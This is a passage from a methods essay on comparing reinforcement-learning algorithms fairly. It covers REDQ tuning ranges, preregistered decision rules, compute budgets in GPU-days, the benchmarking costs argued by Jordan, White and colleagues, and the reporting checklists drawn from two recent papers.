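### Fixed settings and search ranges

Both arms use Chen and colleagues' defaults of 20 critic updates per environment step, ten critics, and two hidden layers of 256 units. They make one actor update per environment step and train for 300,000 steps. The tasks use version 5 of the Gymnasium robots, with pinned releases of Gymnasium and MuJoCo. Both arms share a code base that treats reaching the time limit as an interruption rather than a fall.

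Each arm then has four settings to tune:

| Setting | Stochastic arm | Deterministic arm |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of actor and critics | 0.0001 to 0.001 | the same |
| Batch size | 128, 256 or 512 | the same |
| Exploration | target entropy, −1.5 to 0 per motor | noise, standard deviation 0.054 to 0.242 |
| Setting with no counterpart | learning rate of the temperature, 0.0001 to 0.001 | target noise, standard deviation 0 to 0.4 |

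The two exploration ranges cover roughly the same amounts of randomness. A normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ has entropy $\ln\sigma + 1.42$, which is −1.5 at 0.054 and 0 at 0.242. The match is approximate because SAC squashes its actions into the motor's range. The entropy range includes SAC's default target of −1 per motor and the looser targets, between −0.5 and −0.1 per motor, that REDQ used against MAMC.

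Trying 30 random configurations per algorithm gives a 79% chance of including at least one from the best 5% of the search range. The researcher runs each configuration three times on each of the five robots, rescales the returns by a reference value fixed beforehand for each robot, and picks the configuration with the highest average over its 15 runs. The researcher then runs the chosen configuration 30 times per robot with seeds not used in the search, and only these runs count towards the result.

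### Deciding the verdict in advance

The researcher should also choose in advance which score to use and when in training to measure it. MAMC scored significantly lower than REDQ on one robot early in training and on two others at the end, so a researcher who chose the point after seeing the results could choose which finding to report.

A suitable main outcome is the return over the last five evaluations, each with ten noise-free episodes. For each robot, the researcher divides the difference in return between the arms by the standard deviation between runs, then averages the five results. By the usual power calculation, 30 runs per arm on each robot are enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations on one robot, or an average difference of about 0.32 across all five.

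The plan then fixes what each result will mean:

- If the 95% interval for the average gap excludes zero, one arm is better.
- If the whole interval lies within half a standard deviation of zero, any difference is too small to matter. When the true gap is zero, this happens about 98% of the time.
- If neither holds, the experiment has not settled the question.

An interval from 0.1 to 0.4 satisfies the first two rules and means a real but small lead.

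### Counting the runs

Tuning two arms on five robots, with 30 configurations and three runs per configuration, takes 900 runs. The final evaluation adds 30 runs for each arm on each robot, or 300 in total. At three hours per run, the 1,200 runs take 3,600 GPU-hours, or 150 GPU-days.

Three hours per run is realistic for ordinary methods. The Open RL Benchmark, a public archive of training logs from Huang and colleagues, holds nearly 25,000 runs that took 72,000 hours, an average of 2.9 hours each. REDQ takes much longer because it makes 20 updates per environment step on ten critics. *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* reports that on Ant, SAC with 20 updates per step took 888 milliseconds per environment step, 848 of them on the critics. One critic update therefore took about 42 milliseconds and everything else about 40, so SAC at one update per step would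 need roughly 82. REDQ took 2,336 milliseconds, about 28 times that estimate.

| Plan | Hours per run | Runs | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-like cost, UTD 1, a million steps | 3 | 1,200 | 150 |
| REDQ, UTD 20, 300,000 steps | 25.5 | 1,200 | 1,275 |
| REDQ, UTD 20, a million steps | 85 | 1,200 | 4,250 |
| REDQ, UTD 20, 300,000 steps, 10 configurations | 25.5 | 600 | 638 |
| Fast parallel simulation, assuming 10 minutes a run | 0.17 | 1,200 | 8 |

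The REDQ rows assume hardware on which SAC takes three hours to run a million steps. On the Tesla K80 used for the timings, a 300,000-step REDQ run would take about eight days.

Cutting the search to ten configurations halves the compute, but the chance that at least one of them is among the best 5% falls to 40%. Tuning on shorter runs also saves compute, though at an update-to-data (UTD) ratio of 20 it could select a configuration that diverges later in training.

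Even an instant simulator would cut REDQ's time by less than 3%, because critic updates took 2,277 of its 2,336 milliseconds. The last row of the table takes little compute because parallel methods make far fewer updates per environment step. With fewer updates, the critics have little of the instability that REDQ's ensemble is meant to control, so the result might not hold at an update-to-data ratio of 20.

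### Why a full ranking can cost much more

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argue in *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* that reliable rankings often require more computation than researchers can manage. They ran eight algorithms, including PPO and several older methods, on 14 small tasks such as balancing a pole and crossing a grid, with about 334,000 runs per algorithm on each task and some 37 million in total. They treated the results as the algorithms' true performance, then drew 1,000 simulated experiments from them at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per algorithm on each task.

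They summarized algorithm $i$ by

$$
y_i = \sum_{j}\sum_{k} q_{j,k}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[X_{i,j}]-a_j}{\mathbb{E}[X_{k,j}]-a_j},
$$

where $X_{i,j}$ is the algorithm's final return on task $j$, $a_j$ is the lowest possible return there, and $k$ is a reference algorithm. The weights $q_{j,k}$ set how much each task and reference counts. One version used equal weights. The other found them through a game in which one player picks algorithms to raise the score and the other picks weights to lower it, so that no algorithm can come first only because the weights happen to suit it.

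With 100 runs per pair, the average 95% interval was 0.150 wide under equal weights and 0.183 under the game's weights, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. Under equal weights, intervals from small samples missed the true value more than 5% of the time. This stopped once the sample exceeded 100 runs according to the main text, or reached 50 according to a figure caption. Under the game's weights, the intervals were reliable with far fewer runs but too wide to separate the algorithms.

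Finding the best algorithm took many more runs when the competing algorithms performed similarly, and adding tasks reduced the uncertainty. Under the game's weights, identifying the winner could take 1,000 runs or more per pair, unless one algorithm dominated on every task. Many highly cited papers use one, three or five runs, and Jordan, White and colleagues estimate that reliable intervals would take at least 20 to 50 times as much computation. They conclude that rigorous benchmarking is practical only with thousands of processor cores and algorithms that finish in a few minutes.

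At 1,000 runs per pair, the final runs of the REDQ study alone would number 10,000. Even at three hours each, they would take 1,250 GPU-days.

These figures probably overstate what is needed to answer the REDQ question, because ranking eight algorithms is harder than comparing two. Jordan, White and colleagues also took their algorithms' specifications from the 2020 paper by Jordan and colleagues, which draws new hyperparameters for every run. The spread between runs therefore reflects differences in hyperparameters as well as chance, and is larger than it would be for one tuned configuration.

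The warning about intervals also applies to MuJoCo. In *Policy as Data*, Peng, Gordon and Brantley (2026) simulated their own procedure, which uses ten seeds per task and a bootstrap over the whole suite. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 90.5% of the time.

### Testing an explanation

Jordan, White and colleagues' main objection to benchmarking, ahead of its cost, is that it can show that an algorithm worked well but not why. They recommend adding "scientific testing", the operations researcher John Hooker's term for controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. Of 144 non-theoretical reinforcement learning papers at the NeurIPS 2022 conference, 131 contained benchmark comparisons and 51 contained such experiments.

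Their examples study exploration in a small grid of four rooms, where a nearby goal gives a reward of 5 and a distant one gives 10. One method adds a reward bonus for rarely tried actions, and another starts episodes in rarely visited states. As they predicted, a larger bonus made the program's behavior more varied. But the largest bonus also made the program ignore the real rewards until the bonus had faded, and small ones left it stuck at the nearby goal. A benchmark with one hand-picked bonus would have missed both failures.

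They also measured how close each method's value estimates came to the optimal values across all states. Varying the starting state improved the policy over much more of the grid, but no method came close to the optimum. They suspect that a fixed learning rate is the cause, which a further experiment could check. Each condition took 100 runs, which takes little compute in a small grid.

The approach also works when there is only enough compute for one long run. Jordan, White and colleagues suggest saving a program's state partway through training, changing one part of the program, training briefly, measuring the effect, and then restoring the saved state.

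In the REDQ study, one possible explanation for a stochastic win is that random actions smooth the critics' errors. If so, the stochastic arm's errors should be more even across actions, and more target noise should make the deterministic arm's errors more even too. To measure this, Chen and colleagues run the current policy, subtract the discounted return it collects from the critics' estimate for each state and action, and divide by the absolute value of the average return. A larger standard deviation of the result means less even errors.

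A researcher could save stochastic runs at 100,000 steps, switch copies to a deterministic actor, and train each copy for 10,000 more steps. Each copy uses a thirtieth of the compute of a full run, so 50 copies take under two GPU-days. The copies start with data from a stochastic policy, so this tests only the short-term effect on the critics, not exploration.

Benchmarks play a smaller role in this scheme, checking that an idea still works outside the controlled setting. Several explanations may each pass their own test but account for little of the final return, so the 300 final runs would still be needed to measure the difference.

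### Can shared runs and faster simulators lower the cost?

The Open RL Benchmark lets researchers reuse baselines. Each archived run comes with its hyperparameters and the exact software versions, command and seed, so another group can repeat it. Huang and colleagues tested a change to PPO's value network by reusing archived PPO runs and training only the altered version, which took 45 runs over 15 tasks.

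Reusing archived runs suits this kind of study because the new arm starts from the same code and command as the old one. It works less well for equal tuning, because a baseline archived at one configuration doesn't show how much a search would have improved it. A group that tunes its own method and downloads the baseline therefore recreates the unequal budgets described earlier. An archive of every configuration in a search would help more. Omi and colleagues, for example, used their offline runs to build defaults.

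Smaller releases are also useful. Zhang and colleagues published the results for each seed and the trained parameters of their own controllers, but not everything needed to rerun the baselines. Others can therefore check their statistics, but would have to train a stronger SAC themselves to test it.

GPU simulation makes large numbers of runs realistic, but only for methods that work at low UTDs. The 20-seed test in *CRAX*, with 500 million steps per run, comes to 1,280 runs if all eight of its baselines ran at every seed, slightly more than the REDQ study needs. At five minutes a run, even the 10,000 runs suggested by the harshest estimate would take about 35 GPU-days.

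### Accounting in two recent papers

In October 2026, Peng and colleagues compared a new method, RDA2C, with three baselines under two standards, and labeled each one. RDA2C stores past estimates of how good actions were and fits its policy to them. One version shares SAC's critics, replay buffer and network sizes. For that comparison, they gave SAC the same batch size (512) and frequency of actor updates as RDA2C, and also reported SAC at its library defaults. They scored the matched runs in two ways. The table shows RDA2C's lead over SAC, with ten runs of each.

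| Task | Matched SAC, best test score | Default SAC, best test score | Matched SAC, final training return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −3.4% | +4.8% | +7.9% |
| HalfCheetah | −5.9% | −3.2% | −7.0% |
| Hopper | +1.9% | +1.8% | +28.8% |
| Humanoid | −3.4% | −0.6% | +4.3% |
| Walker2d | +10.4% | +16.4% | +30.2% |

On Ant, RDA2C scores lower than the matched SAC but higher than the default SAC. RDA2C compares much more favorably on training returns, which include exploration noise, than on test scores. Across all eight tasks, its average lead on the matched test scores is 0.64%, with an interval from −2.80% to 4.06%. Peng and colleagues call this a match.

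The third baseline, AAPDA, ran at its released settings with no tuning, so the comparison gives little evidence of how a tuned AAPDA would do. RDA2C's average lead over it was 41.8%, but the median lead was 13.8%, because AAPDA did very badly on Humanoid. The matched comparisons also have a weakness, because Peng and colleagues varied several of RDA2C's own settings but report no comparable search for SAC.

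In BAPR, a study of a HalfCheetah whose motors reverse direction, Zhang and colleagues ran a five-seed pilot, then froze the method, seeds, training budgets and decision rule before training ten new seeds. The rule required a positive average gain over each baseline, a 95% interval above zero, and wins on at least 8 of 10 seeds and 24 of 30 combinations of seed and test sequence. Against SAC, their method met the first two conditions but won on only 7 seeds and 23 combinations, so they reported that the study had not met the rule.

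The win count was a demanding criterion. A method with a true win rate of 80% gets at least 8 wins out of 10 in only about 68% of experiments. Before adopting a rule, researchers should calculate how often a good method would pass it.

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues also count the updates that took effect. They ran the original code of RE-SAC, a rival method, with a budget of 525,000 critic updates. Between 524,774 and 524,790 took effect, because low-precision arithmetic occasionally forces the program to skip one. This shortfall of about 0.04% can't explain why RE-SAC scored below zero. The appendix also shows that RE-SAC updated its actor 262,500 times, half as often as BAPR updated its controller. Matching only the number of critic updates would have hidden this difference.

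Zhang and colleagues disclose two further gaps. BAPR depends on a separate network that identifies which motors have reversed. That network trained on 178,000 labeled transitions outside the matched budget, not counting the training of the policies that generated them. The original runs also mixed two software setups with different simulator versions, in proportions that differed by method. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained five more seeds with matching versions, and BAPR beat SAC on all five.

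### What a paper should report

| Item | What to state | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of fairness | what the comparison holds equal, separately for each baseline | crediting one component with the win of a whole package |
| Updates | critic and actor updates per environment step, and how many took effect | mistaking extra training for a better algorithm |
| Networks | number of critics, layer sizes and total weights | mistaking a larger system for a better algorithm |
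| Task and software | task version, simulator release and code base | comparing scores from different tasks |
| Tuning | search ranges, configurations and runs for every method, including baselines | comparing a tuned method with an untuned one |
| Final runs | number of runs, with seeds separate from tuning | reporting a lucky configuration's score |
| Score | exploration on or off, which evaluations count, any smoothing | ranking methods by different measures |
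| Analysis | main outcome, reading point and smallest gap that matters, fixed beforehand | choosing the test that gives the preferred answer |
| Cost | hardware, hours and environment steps, including tuning and pretrained parts | hiding data or computation that a user would need |
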